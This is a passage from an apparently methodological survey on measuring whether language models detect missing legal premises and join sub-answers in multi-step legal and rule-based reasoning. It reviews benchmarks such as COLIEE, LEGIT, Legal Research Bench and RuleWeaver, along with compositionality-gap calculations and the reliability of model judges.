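A model can still use a premise deleted from the prompt if it learned that premise in training. For example, if a tester deletes section 5 of the *Theft Act*, which defines "belonging to another", a model may still recall the definition and answer "yes". That answer may be legally correct, but it doesn't show whether the model detected the missing premise. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing statutes, or by changing enough names, numbers and definitions in real ones that recall no longer helps.

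Changing the numbers in a test question can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Kordjamshidi and colleagues altered the amounts in public tax questions and in the tax rules themselves. On yes/no questions that required arithmetic, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, while the older GPT-4o stayed at 80%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the false claims in the new questions differed from the correct tax by only about 1 to 5%, which may have made them harder to reject. GPT-5 scored 90% on other questions that were reworded without changing their numbers, so paraphrasing alone may not be enough to expose memorized answers.

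Another option is to keep the questions private. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) used two groups of US bar exam questions in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. They published the historical questions, which had already appeared in a public collection that developers may train on. The other group was 1,815 practice questions from a commercial workbook, which they kept private, partly for copyright reasons, and reported on separately. Private questions are more likely to be new to a model, but other researchers can't check them for mistakes.

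### What existing test sets can contribute

The same paper introduced Housing Statute QA, the largest of the sets discussed here. It comes from a database of eviction law in more than 50 US states and territories. Legally trained researchers and students had built the database by searching each jurisdiction's law, answering a fixed list of questions and citing the statutes they relied on. Zheng and colleagues kept the yes/no questions and split the multiple-choice ones into yes/no questions. For example, a question about which of five types of landlord the eviction law explicitly regulates became five questions, such as "Are corporate landlords explicitly regulated by eviction law?"

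This produced 6,853 yes/no questions with supporting statutes, and another 9,297 for which the team could not identify a statute. GPT-4o-mini answered 71.7% of the first group correctly when given statutes that a search system had found, about 24 percentage points more than without them. The other model tested was a small version of Llama 3. Both models date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model.

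The set is a weak test of whether a model connects its sub-answers, because most questions have only one or two supporting statutes. It is also a risky test of the default "no". When a researcher left "corporate landlords" unticked, the derived question presumably got the answer "no" because nothing in the state's law mentioned them. That "no" is based on a search of the whole state's law, but a model sees only a few statutes. A model that treats silence as "no" will often match the label without good reason. For questions about what the law "explicitly" regulates, treating silence as "no" is even correct. A tester could still adapt the set by choosing questions that depend on a definition in a second statute, deleting the definition and having lawyers label the result.

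COLIEE, the annual Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment, has the opposite weakness. Its questions require close reading, but its labels are too coarse. Task 4 supplies a statement from the Japanese bar exam and the relevant articles of law, and a system answers "Y" or "N". *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a participating team, describes the task both as deciding whether the articles entail or contradict the statement and as deciding whether they entail it.

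The two descriptions differ when the articles neither prove nor disprove a statement. No label fits under the first description, while the second gives "N", which then covers both "contradicted" and "not established". A model that found no support for a statement therefore gets the same credit as one that found a contradiction. Such open statements are probably rare, because exam statements normally have a definite answer and the organisers supply the relevant articles. But the labels don't show how rare they are, or whether a model reached a correct "N" by mistaking a lack of support for a contradiction.

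The way a team reads its model's output can add to the number of "no" answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*, used a program that searched each response for a conclusion and recorded "N" unless it found a positive answer. If a model had written "cannot be decided", the program would have counted it as a "no". A tester should record abstentions and unreadable answers separately.

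Scores on Task 4 have risen quickly. In 2025, with 1,206 training questions, the best system got 66 of 73 test questions right (90.4%), and the next best scored 82.2%. In 2026, the best system got 79 of 82 right (96.3%). To reduce the risk that a model had seen the questions, both rounds admitted only open models released before a cutoff date (July 2024 for the 2025 round), so the scores don't cover the strongest commercial systems. The best 2026 system made only three errors, too few to show much about whether mistakes lean towards "no". In the related Task 3, where a system also has to find the articles, Ngo and colleagues tried a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which answered 73 of 82 questions correctly.

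In one of their Task 4 entries, the prompt may have created a default "no". It told DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, to work through five strict steps and reject a statement if it detected a mismatch or a leap in logic. This entry got 41 of 82 questions right, while the same model with worked examples instead of strict steps got 72. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the strict rules made the model default to "Incorrect/Neutral", a phrase that merges the two meanings of "N". But the strict prompt had scored between 78% and 90% on three earlier test sets. Without a count of "Y" and "N" answers, we can't rule out a fault in reading the output, which would explain the result equally well.

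KoBLEX and GRACE avoid the two-label problem by requiring written answers, but their published results do not measure either failure directly. In KoBLEX, GPT-4o scored 55.0 out of 100 when given no legal provisions and 67.3 with Lee and colleagues' best search method. They ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off because its answers were too long and unfocused with it on, so the results do not show how it performs as a reasoning model.

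KoBLEX's marking instructions also heavily penalise a response that says the context does not include the answer and then makes general statements. This is fair when the model has every provision it needs. But even the best system found exactly the right provisions for only 27% of the questions, so a response could lose marks for truthfully saying that a provision is missing.

For GRACE, Xu and colleagues tested only a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training it on the set. They compared its answers with the reference answers by wording and by the sections cited, and checked its quotations against the Act. None of these measures shows whether the model detected a missing fact. When the researchers withheld the whole Act, the trained model still quoted it, and 83% of its quotations did not match the text, compared with about 20% when it had the Act. A model may therefore invent text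 for a provision that a tester has deleted, so the tester should check the quotations in an answer before classing it as a default "no" or a correct "yes".

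## Measuring whether a model connects its sub-answers

Final-answer accuracy does not show whether a model connects its sub-answers, because wrong sub-answers also lower it. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, gave 16 language models two sets of two-step questions and also asked each step separately. In their own set, AgentCoMa, a model might have to work out which tools in a garage are electrical and then add them up. The other set, Bamboogle, requires two pieces of general knowledge. The models averaged 51% on AgentCoMa and 52% on Bamboogle.

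The errors behind these scores were very different. In about three-quarters of the wrong answers on AgentCoMa, the model had answered both steps correctly when asked each one separately, while in more than 80% of the wrong answers on Bamboogle, it had got at least one step wrong. So better knowledge would help on Bamboogle but do little for AgentCoMa.

### Calculating the compositionality gap

The compositionality gap separates these two causes. It measures how often a model gets the overall answer wrong when it answers the sub-questions correctly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) credits the idea to a 2022 paper by Press and colleagues.

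To calculate the gap, a tester asks the full question and each sub-question in separate conversations, so that one answer cannot help with another. Suppose a test has 100 questions with three sub-questions each, and a model answers 90% of the sub-questions correctly. If its errors are independent, it gets all three sub-questions right for about 73 of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If it answers the full question correctly in 58 of those 73 cases, the gap is the remaining 15 out of 73, or about 21%.

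The other 27 questions matter too. On yes/no questions, a model often reaches the right conclusion despite a wrong sub-answer. Suppose it does so on 10 of the 27:

| | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sub-answers right | 58 | 15 | 73 |
| At least one sub-answer wrong | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The model answers 68% of the questions correctly. Of its 32 errors, 15 come from failing to join correct sub-answers, and the other 17 involve at least one wrong sub-answer. If the model always joined its sub-answers correctly, its accuracy would rise to at least 83%, compared with about 79% if every sub-answer were correct but it joined them no better than before.

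A model that gets each of seven sub-questions right 90% of the time would get all seven right on only 48 of 100 questions if its errors were independent, so a low score on long questions doesn't by itself show that the model failed to connect its sub-answers. Testers should count the questions with every sub-answer right rather than multiply percentages, because errors are rarely independent. On Bamboogle, the models averaged 69% on each step, which would predict 48% for both steps together, but they got both right on 53% of questions.

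Published gaps are not always comparable. Alazraki and colleagues subtract overall accuracy from the share of questions with both steps right, which gives 80 − 51 = 29 percentage points for AgentCoMa. In the invented example, the same subtraction gives 73 − 68 = 5 points, because the ten lucky conclusions offset most of the joining failures. The result can also be negative. The study's crowd-workers got both AgentCoMa steps right 78.9% of the time and the full question right 82.8% of the time, although different people answered each part.

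Khandelwal and Pavlick report the gap as a share. On four simple two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country a park is in, they found a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 and 31% for its reasoning model R1. Alazraki and colleagues instead found gaps as large in reasoning models as in ordinary ones, but the reasoning models among their main 16 were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Neither study used legal questions.

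With 73 questions, an observed gap of 21% is compatible with a true gap of about 13% to 31%. If the sub-questions are yes/no, some of the 73 will include sub-answers the model guessed correctly, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Asking the model to cite the provision behind each sub-answer reduces this error.

Asking a sub-question also reveals that the issue matters. In the tenancy example, a model may correctly answer "Is the City Housing Board an enforcement body?" and still fail the full question because it did not raise the issue of the Board's status on its own. The gap therefore combines failures to raise a sub-issue with failures to use its result.

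### Supplying the correct sub-answers

One way to separate them is to give the model increasing help with the same question. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, did this with 354 mathematics problems. Each model tried the problem alone, then with a list of intermediate steps, then with the list and the correct answer to every step. The models also tried each step separately. The list left out the final step because its answer would reveal the solution.

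In the tenancy example, the tester would supply the finding that the Board is an enforcement body, but not that the complaint was a protected report, since drawing that conclusion is the step under test. For a model that answers every sub-question correctly on its own, the results would mean roughly this:

| Help the model needs to answer correctly | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| None | None on this question |
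| The list of sub-issues | It did not identify the sub-issues |
| The list and the correct sub-answers | It made a mistake on a sub-issue while working on the whole question |
| It fails even with both | It cannot join the sub-answers, or the question is faulty |

The failure in the last row was the most common type for all six models Wang and colleagues tested, occurring in 33% to 48% of the problems. These shares come from a deliberately difficult set of problems, which the team chose because a small model could solve every step but not the whole problem.

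Many of the apparent joining failures were faults in the test. After the team removed cases that another model had flagged as grading errors, the range fell to 24–37%. The team also rechecked 18 problems it had classed as genuine joining failures. Five had a faulty reference answer and one had a wrong answer to an intermediate step. When a different small model, Qwen3-8B, was given the intermediate answers, it solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. But it failed all eight attempts at one problem, even though it had solved both steps every time and was given both answers. gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in six of eight attempts.

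Some of the lists also left out a step needed for the solution. A legal issue tree can have the same defect, so a lawyer should check that the conclusion follows from the sub-answers supplied.

In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to law. They gave 17 models 3,123 questions from the Brazilian bar exam and revealed more of an expert's solution at each stage: the facts, the issue, the name of the law, the text of the rule, its application and finally the conclusion. A model that succeeds only after seeing the application had the facts and the rule but did not combine them correctly. However, an expert's application of the rule often gives the answer away, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

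Calais and colleagues also report "stable accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right at all seven stages, including the first, where it gets no help. Medium-sized models scored up to 30 percentage points lower on this measure. Random errors alone would lower the score, since a model that was right 95% of the time at each stage, independently, would pass all seven only about 70% of the time. But the instability remained when the researchers took a majority vote over several attempts, so random error is unlikely to explain all of it.

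### Marking answers with issue trees

A tester can look for the sub-answers in the model's full response instead of asking the sub-questions separately. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIT, a Korean dataset with an issue tree for each of 24,406 civil and administrative judgments.

In one case, a man died with a rice cake in his mouth, and the beneficiaries of his insurance claimed 54 million won. The main question, or root, is whether the insurer must pay. Below it is the issue of whether the policy covers the death, which has two sub-issues: whether the death was sudden and fortuitous, and whether he choked, which would make the cause external. The court answered "yes" to the first. It found the evidence of choking insufficient, so the burden of proof justified a "no" on the second, and the insurer did not have to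 pay.

To build the trees, Lee and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each issue, then correct its draft. Gemini also wrote the description of the facts that the tested models receive. The team excluded cases whose outcome depends on a judge's discretion, such as the amount of compensation for pain and suffering. They corrected the 300 test cases by hand but left the training cases as they were. In a sample of 50 training cases, 46 were fully answerable, three were partly answerable and one was not answerable at all.

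A response can earn ten points: five for the correct court order, two for coverage and three for correctness. Coverage means the response raises an issue, and correctness means it also reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. The coverage and correctness points are divided equally among the issues below the root.

The fragmented tenancy answer shows what this score can miss. Its tree has four issues below the root: whether the tenant complained in writing, whether the Board is an enforcement body, whether the complaint was therefore a protected report, and whether the notice came within 180 days. The answer raises all four and gets three right, but its final "no" is wrong:

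0 + 2 + (3 × 3/4) = 4.25 points

The single word "yes" would score 5. A marker has to look at which findings are right and wrong, rather than at the total, to find the missing connection. The findings on the writing and the Board are both right, but the conclusion that depends on them (their "parent" issue) is wrong.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two types of error. In a decomposition error, the model fails to identify the sub-issues. In the insurance case, for example, the small model EXAONE-3.5-7.8B never listed the conditions for an insured accident. In a deduction error, the model reaches a wrong conclusion on an issue it did identify, as when the reasoning model o3 concluded that the man had choked. Deduction errors include both failing to connect correct sub-answers and misjudging the evidence.

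They then compared how often models got a parent issue right depending on how the response handled its sub-issues. Models did best when every sub-issue they covered was right, much worse when they covered none, and worst when they got at least one covered sub-issue wrong. This pattern does not prove that errors on sub-issues caused the errors on parent issues, since a difficult case can produce both.

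The third situation comes closest to isolating a failure to connect sub-answers, but it does not require the response to cover every sub-issue. A tenancy answer that considered only whether the complaint was in writing, and never mentioned the Board, would qualify. To isolate the failure, a tester would need to count only the parent issues whose sub-issues the response covers fully and correctly. The share of those parent issues that the response gets wrong is a compositionality gap within a single response. This measure avoids the hints that separate sub-questions give the model, but it leaves out every question where the model overlooked a sub-issue.

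None of the 12 models that Lee and colleagues tested came near full marks. The best, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71 points. When they trained the small model Gemma-3-4B with the LEGIT score as its reward, the model's average rose from 4.02 to 4.77, but it covered fewer issues than before. Evaluations should therefore report coverage and correctness separately, since the total can rise while one of them falls. Using the court order alone as the reward raised the score only to 4.31 and produced fewer correct orders than using the full score.

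### Checking each stage with a program

People can disagree about what counts as the same issue or conclusion in a court judgment. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simplified model of US trade secret law in which a program can calculate every correct answer.

The model represents a case as a set of factors, which are standard facts that each favour one side. In a lawsuit over an alleged trade secret theft, for example, "took security measures" favours the plaintiff and "waived confidentiality" favours the defendant. A hierarchy connects factors to broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and those concerns to legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret. Each connection is strong or weak.

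The tested model compares a current case with an earlier one, the precedent, in three tasks:

- **Task 1:** list the distinctions, the differences that make the precedent a poor guide. A distinction is either a factor that helped the precedent's winner and is absent from the current case, or a factor that favours the precedent's loser and is present only in the current case.
- **Task 2:** decide whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a given distinction. A lawyer can emphasise it if it supports a concern that nothing on the same side supports in the other case, and downplay it if something else there does.
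- **Task 3:** list every significant distinction, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasise but not downplay.

Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent took no security measures and lost. The current plaintiff also took none, but this defendant knew that the information was confidential. That knowledge is a distinction between the cases. It supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and no factor in the precedent supports that concern for the plaintiff. A lawyer can therefore emphasise the distinction but not downplay it, so it is significant.

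A factor with only a weak connection to a concern is blocked, and stops counting, if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong connection to it. For example, a plaintiff's security measures can block a waiver of confidentiality. To decide whether a distinction matters, a model has to follow the distinction's connections upwards, look for alternatives in the other case and check whether anything blocks them.

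A symbolic solver, a program that applies these rules exactly, supplied the correct answers to 253 examples of each task. All the models got every example of Task 1 right, but their scores then fell sharply:

| Model | Task 2 accuracy | Task 3 accuracy | Extra reasoning on wrong answers, Task 2 | Extra reasoning on wrong answers, Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% | 3% | 0% |
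| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% | −1% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% | 19% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 78.66% | 33.99% | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 30.04% | 0.00% | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low Task 3 scores to difficulty integrating several steps, but errors on individual sub-answers might explain nearly all of Qwen3's low score. Task 3 requires the complete list, so a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If Qwen3 judged four distinctions independently at its Task 2 accuracy, it would get all four right 38% of the time, close to its actual Task 3 score of 34%.

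Task 2 errors explain less of the low Task 3 score for GPT-5. Each case has four factors, so a pair of cases has at most eight distinctions. Even with all eight, GPT-5's Task 2 accuracy would predict a Task 3 score of about 52%, more than twice its actual 23%. Either GPT-5 has trouble carrying out the steps together, or the distinctions in Task 3 were harder, which is possible because each task used separately generated examples. Asking GPT-5 about every distinction in each Task 3 example separately would show which explanation is right and measure the true compositionality gap.

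The last two columns show the average length of the reasoning behind wrong and right answers. On Task 2, GPT-5 used 4,456 tokens (words or parts of words) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned slightly less on its wrong answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for almost the same length on both in Task 3, so longer reasoning on wrong answers is not as consistent a pattern as Zhang and colleagues describe. The pattern does not show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since hard examples probably lead to both. The ordinary version of Qwen3, which did not write out long reasoning first, did far worse than the reasoning version.

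### What a written reasoning trace can show

A model's reasoning trace, the chain of steps it writes, can help locate an error. In one Task 3 example, the trace of gpt-oss-120b shows that the model overlooked a factor in the precedent that supported the same legal issue through a different concern. Because it missed this link, the model called a distinction significant when a lawyer could have downplayed it. The solver's rules confirm the mistake.

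A trace that looks sound is weaker evidence, because the answer may not have depended on the written steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal states of Llama 3 (3B) as it answered two-step questions without writing any steps. They could usually detect the intermediate answer when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but not when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. Their method may have missed signs of the first step, and reasoning models work differently. Still, the result suggests that a model can answer a two-step question without taking the expected first step, so a trace that includes that step does not prove that the answer depended on it.

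Some evidence suggests that the steps a model writes reflect what the problem requires. Wang and colleagues found that when models solved mathematics problems without help, their solutions contained the expected intermediate answers about three to four times as often as intermediate answers from unrelated problems. But this does not show that the final answers depended on the intermediate ones.

A tester can check that dependence with a matched version of the question. If a trace says section 10 applies because the Board is an enforcement body, but the answer stays "yes" in a version where regulation 4 excludes the Board, the model was probably not relying on the reason it gave. If a model lets users supply the beginning of the trace, the tester can instead reverse the finding about the Board in that text and have the model continue. An unchanged answer is then harder to interpret, because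 the model may have noticed and corrected the altered step.

### How reliable model judges are

Marking traces by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues note in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* that reference data for marking legal answers is costly to produce. Human marking costs less when an issue tree is already available. Seven lawyers in two groups marked responses to 44 LEGIT cases, with about 300 issues in total, in under 13 hours of combined work. At their pay rate, that cost about $2,400.

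The two groups of lawyers agreed closely on the scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge used for the main LEGIT results, reached 0.74. Smaller open models did much worse, and Gemma-3-4B reached only 0.20. Judges also agreed with one another more when they scored each issue separately than when they gave the whole response a score out of ten.

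The judges' mistakes were mostly to mark issues as covered when they weren't. Of 148 issues that one group of lawyers marked as not covered, the other group marked 17 as covered, while GPT-4.1 marked 103 (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026, conference version). The judges tended to accept a similar legal concept as the same one. A lenient judge can mark a skipped sub-issue as covered, and so misclassify a decomposition error.

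A strict program makes the opposite mistake and rejects correct answers. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with their automatic checker on 997 mathematics responses. In 12.7% of all cases, GPT-5.5 accepted a response and the checker rejected it, while the reverse happened in only 0.1%. The team examined 34 disagreements and attributed about two-thirds to the checker's strictness or a faulty reference answer. In the rest, GPT-5.5 was too lenient, mostly because it gave credit for unfinished work.

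The LEGIT agreement figures cover whether a response raises an issue and reaches the right conclusion on it, but not whether it uses that conclusion later, which matters most for detecting fragmented analysis. A tester who also scores this should ask the judge to quote the sentence where the response uses the earlier conclusion. The tester should also have lawyers score a sample of the same responses on this point, to measure separately how well they agree with the judge.

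## Evidence that models lose accuracy when sources must be joined

Models usually score lower on questions that combine several sources, but these questions also require them to find more information and give them more chances to make a mistake. Three recent tests show this drop on legal or rule-based questions. Three studies on other subjects look more closely at what goes wrong when the model already has the evidence.

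### Legal research across several authorities

The 17 August 2026 version of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests models as research agents on US law. Practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, and the published scores come from a private subset of 208. An agent has up to three hours per question to search case law and the web, read what it finds and submit an answer.

One of the public sample questions concerns a Virginia trucking company that leases two refrigerated trailers from a financing company. The trucking company chose the trailers, and the financing company bought them from the manufacturer. The compressors fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Can the trucking company stop paying, and is the financing company responsible for the defects?

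Both answers depend on the definition of "finance lease" in Virginia's commercial code. If the lease meets that definition and is not a consumer lease, another section makes the haulier's duty to pay irrevocable once it has accepted the trailers. Two other sections add implied warranties to leases, but not to finance leases. A model that overlooked the definition could read the warranty sections accurately and still blame the wrong company.

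For each question, lawyers wrote a checklist of 1 to 31 points (9.35 on average) that a correct answer must contain. Under the main measure, all-pass, an answer counts as correct only if it contains every point. GPT-5.4 marks the answers. It agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than individual lawyers did (83.4%).

The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 55.29% of the questions but earned 90.58% of the available points, which means many of its failed answers were mostly right.

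Vals AI also labels the questions that require a model to reconcile several authorities, for example by comparing jurisdictions, resolving conflicting precedents or working out how two legal regimes interact. The pooled all-pass score on these questions was 20.7%, compared with 28.4% overall. It was 11 percentage points lower than on questions that don't need reconciliation, and every model's score dropped by between 6 and 17 points. The scores by question type cover 14 models, not including Claude Opus 5, and their average matches the pooled figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 14 on reconciliation questions, at 40%.

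The all-pass rule may explain much of this drop, because it makes longer checklists harder to pass whatever they contain. The pooled figures imply a score of about 32% on questions without reconciliation. A model that met each point independently 88% of the time would get that score on nine-point checklists, but only 22% on 12-point ones. Three extra points could therefore account for nearly the whole drop, even if no single point were harder. Extra points are plausible, since a comparison of two states has to cover the law of both. Vals AI does not report checklist length or partial credit by question type, either of which would help settle this.

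Reconciliation questions may also require an agent to find more documents. The mix of subjects could matter too, because models did much worse in family law than in health law. But extra complications do not always lower the score. Questions about whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed had a pooled score of 27.3%, close to the overall figure.

Even a fair comparison would count errors other than failures to connect sub-answers. A question about the law of two states may have parts that don't depend on each other, as the KoBLEX question about registering a polling agency does.

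### Contract clauses that depend on one another

Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) based the questions in *COMPACT* on links between contract clauses. They used GPT-4o to identify who must, may or must not do what, and when, in the clauses of 633 contracts. GPT-4o then connected the clauses in a graph with six types of link. For example, one clause may define a term used in another clause, create an exception to that clause or set a condition for it. A human reviewer judged 91.4% of the links correct in a sample of ten contracts.

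ACE is a test of 4,700 scenarios that GPT-4o wrote from groups of linked contract clauses. The model under test reads the clauses and a scenario, then decides whether a party complied with the contract, broke it, or did something the clauses don't cover. Many scenarios are deliberately misleading, with a party that complied doing something suspicious or a party that broke the contract having a plausible excuse. A legal expert checked 50 scenarios and found the label correct in 46.

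The team tested five small models, none of them a reasoning model, before and after training them on 3,240 of the scenarios. The training examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The team also tested the models on ContractNLI, an older set of questions about whether a contract supports a statement:

| Model | ACE before training | ACE after training | ContractNLI before training | ContractNLI after training |
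|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 42.4% | 78.9% | 12.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama 8B | 34.5% | 77.6% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.2% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 42.5% | 75.8% | 53.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8% | 78.5% | 62.5% | 64.2% |

Llama 8B, which had the lowest score, probably gave the same answer almost every time, so its score doesn't show whether it can link clauses. Of the 1,100 test scenarios, 380 have the answer "compliant", so a model that always gave that answer would score 34.5%, exactly what Llama 8B scored. Its macro-F1, which averages performance across the three answers, was 17.5, close to the roughly 17.1 that always answering "compliant" would give. Singh and colleagues conclude from the first column that reasoning across clauses is a fundamental challenge for state-of-the-art models, but these models are far from the state of the art.

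The paper's introduction reports a substantial gap between single-clause and multi-clause tasks, but the results include no single-clause version of ACE. The nearest substitute is ContractNLI, which the abstract describes as a single-clause task. Before training, three of the five models did better on ContractNLI than on ACE, and the other two did much worse. After training, all five did better on ACE. The two tests differ in too many ways for either pattern to show the effect of adding clauses.

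Training raised the ACE scores by 22 to 43 points, while the ContractNLI scores changed by between −4 and +12. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to ACE. In the misleading scenarios, innocent parties look guilty and guilty parties look innocent, so a model could learn to reverse its first impression without reading the clauses. Claude Sonnet 4 judged compliance correctly only 38.6% of the time from the scenario alone, but it had not been trained on such scenarios. Training one of the small models on the scenarios without the clauses would show how much accuracy it can gain from this shortcut.

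### Rules that feed into other rules

The 96 questions in *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) each need exactly five rules but vary in how much those rules depend on one another. In some questions, the rules apply separately and their results are combined only at the end, while in others the result of one rule determines how the next applies. The rules come from contracts, government reports, how-to guides and book summaries, and a language model made them more complicated by adding conditions, exceptions and conflicts.

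Each of the eleven models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, received a story of about 750 words and a list of 200 rules, most of them irrelevant. Reasoning modes were off where the settings allowed it. Another language model scored each answer out of 100. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.76 to 0.84, while scores from pairs of human markers correlated at 0.94 or higher.

The average score fell from 68.1 on questions whose longest chain had two steps to 40.0 for three steps and 31.2 for four. Every question needs five rules, so this drop is better evidence about connecting results than a comparison of short and long questions. But chain length correlated only modestly with the score (−0.29), so other differences between questions matter more. The marking scheme may also produce part of the drop, since it gives 28 of the 100 points for following the chain and stating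 intermediate conclusions, which is easier when the chain is short.

Combining different kinds of source had a smaller effect. The average score fell by 4 points when the five rules came from several kinds of text instead of one, and two of the eleven models improved. Models cited fewer of the rules they needed (a drop of 12 points) but applied those they cited slightly more accurately. The mixture therefore seems to have made the rules harder to find rather than harder to apply.

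Of the 291 answers that cited all five necessary rules, 218 (75%) had what Yu and colleagues call an integration error, meaning that the answer failed to break the problem down, reach a sound intermediate conclusion or follow the chain of reasoning. But 191 of the 291 misapplied at least one rule they cited, and the paper does not report how many answers had both problems. Between 27 and 100 of the answers (9% to 34%) therefore applied the rules correctly but failed to join them.

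In one of two published examples of integration errors, a model applied several rules correctly one at a time but overlooked the rule that turns their results into definite duties to pay premiums and provide funding. It therefore described those duties as pending or contingent. The overlooked rule was in the supplied list, so the answer was wrong, though it might pass for a careful abstention.

The other example is fragmented analysis in the strict sense. The model correctly found that a corrected disclosure blocked any further notification or escalation, but it treated that point as closed and did not use it when analysing two later rules, one on documenting an invention and the other on an amendment.

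A shorter list of rules would help with the first error but not the second. When Yu and colleagues gave MiniMax-M2.7 only the five rules it needed, its score rose from 25.4 to 40.5, but it still lost more than half the points.

### Chemistry questions with the evidence supplied

Similar losses occur outside law. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models, seven of them reasoning models, on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and the model answers from them. Each model answered under three conditions:

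| What the model had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 37.2% |
| Exactly the paragraphs needed, all at once | 69.1% |
| A search tool, used in up to five rounds | 80.9% |

In the second condition, the model is given all the relevant documents and no irrelevant ones, about 750 tokens of text even for a four-hop question. The models still got almost a third of the questions wrong, and all seven reasoning models scored between 71% and 74%.

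Missing information in the supplied paragraphs may explain some of the errors, since the models did better when they searched for themselves, but it cannot explain all of them. When Astaraki and colleagues supplied the same paragraphs and told the models to reason step by step, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56% to 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already in its reasoning mode, rose from 73% to 83%. For at least those ten points, the paragraphs were sufficient and Claude had not made full use of them.

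In the search condition, on average, 87.3% of a model's wrong answers came after the search had found the evidence for the correct answer. Counting only cases in which the search had covered every hop, the figure was 58.6%. Astaraki and colleagues call these errors composition failures and describe synthesis as the main bottleneck.

The label "composition failure" covers more than failures to join sources. A wrong answer qualifies whenever the correct one appears somewhere in the retrieved text, which could run to about 18 passages at a time. A model that picks the wrong compound from those passages may have chosen badly between similar names. The label can even apply to one-hop questions, which require no joining. The percentage is also a share of errors, so it is a poor guide to how often a model fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 12% of all questions wrong. GPT-5 had the lowest share of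 composition failures (71.8%), apparently because it more often missed the evidence altogether.

On questions that a model could not answer without documents, average accuracy was 77.9% when the search had covered every hop, so about 22% of answers were wrong even with complete evidence. When the search missed at least one hop, accuracy was still 49.2%. The models must often have guessed the missing fact, remembered it or reached the answer without it, so some of these questions probably didn't require every hop.

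When given the necessary paragraphs, all eleven models failed on 8 one-hop, 21 two-hop, 15 three-hop and 29 four-hop questions, so difficulty did not rise steadily with the number of hops.

### Sound steps that do not support the answer

A model can also reason correctly at every step and still give an answer that does not follow. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, measured how often this happens on general-knowledge questions. They took 1,300 questions from the public collections 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA and discarded a third because the question was unclear or the evidence did not settle the reference answer. Three open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B) answered the remaining 866 with all the evidence supplied and without a reasoning mode.

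Two annotators marked each of the 2,598 answers. They called an answer locally sound if every step followed from the evidence or from earlier steps, and globally sufficient if the steps addressed the question and established the final answer. An answer that is locally sound but not globally sufficient has a "local-global gap".

For example, Qwen3-8B was asked which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly found that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first but answered *Please Give*.

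The annotators found this gap in 145 answers, or 5.6% of the total. It accounted for 132 of the 484 wrong answers (27%). The 145 cases fall into three groups:

| What went wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| The steps establish the correct answer, but the model gives a different one | 69 |
| The steps pursue a different question | 51 |
| The steps stop before they establish the correct answer | 25 |

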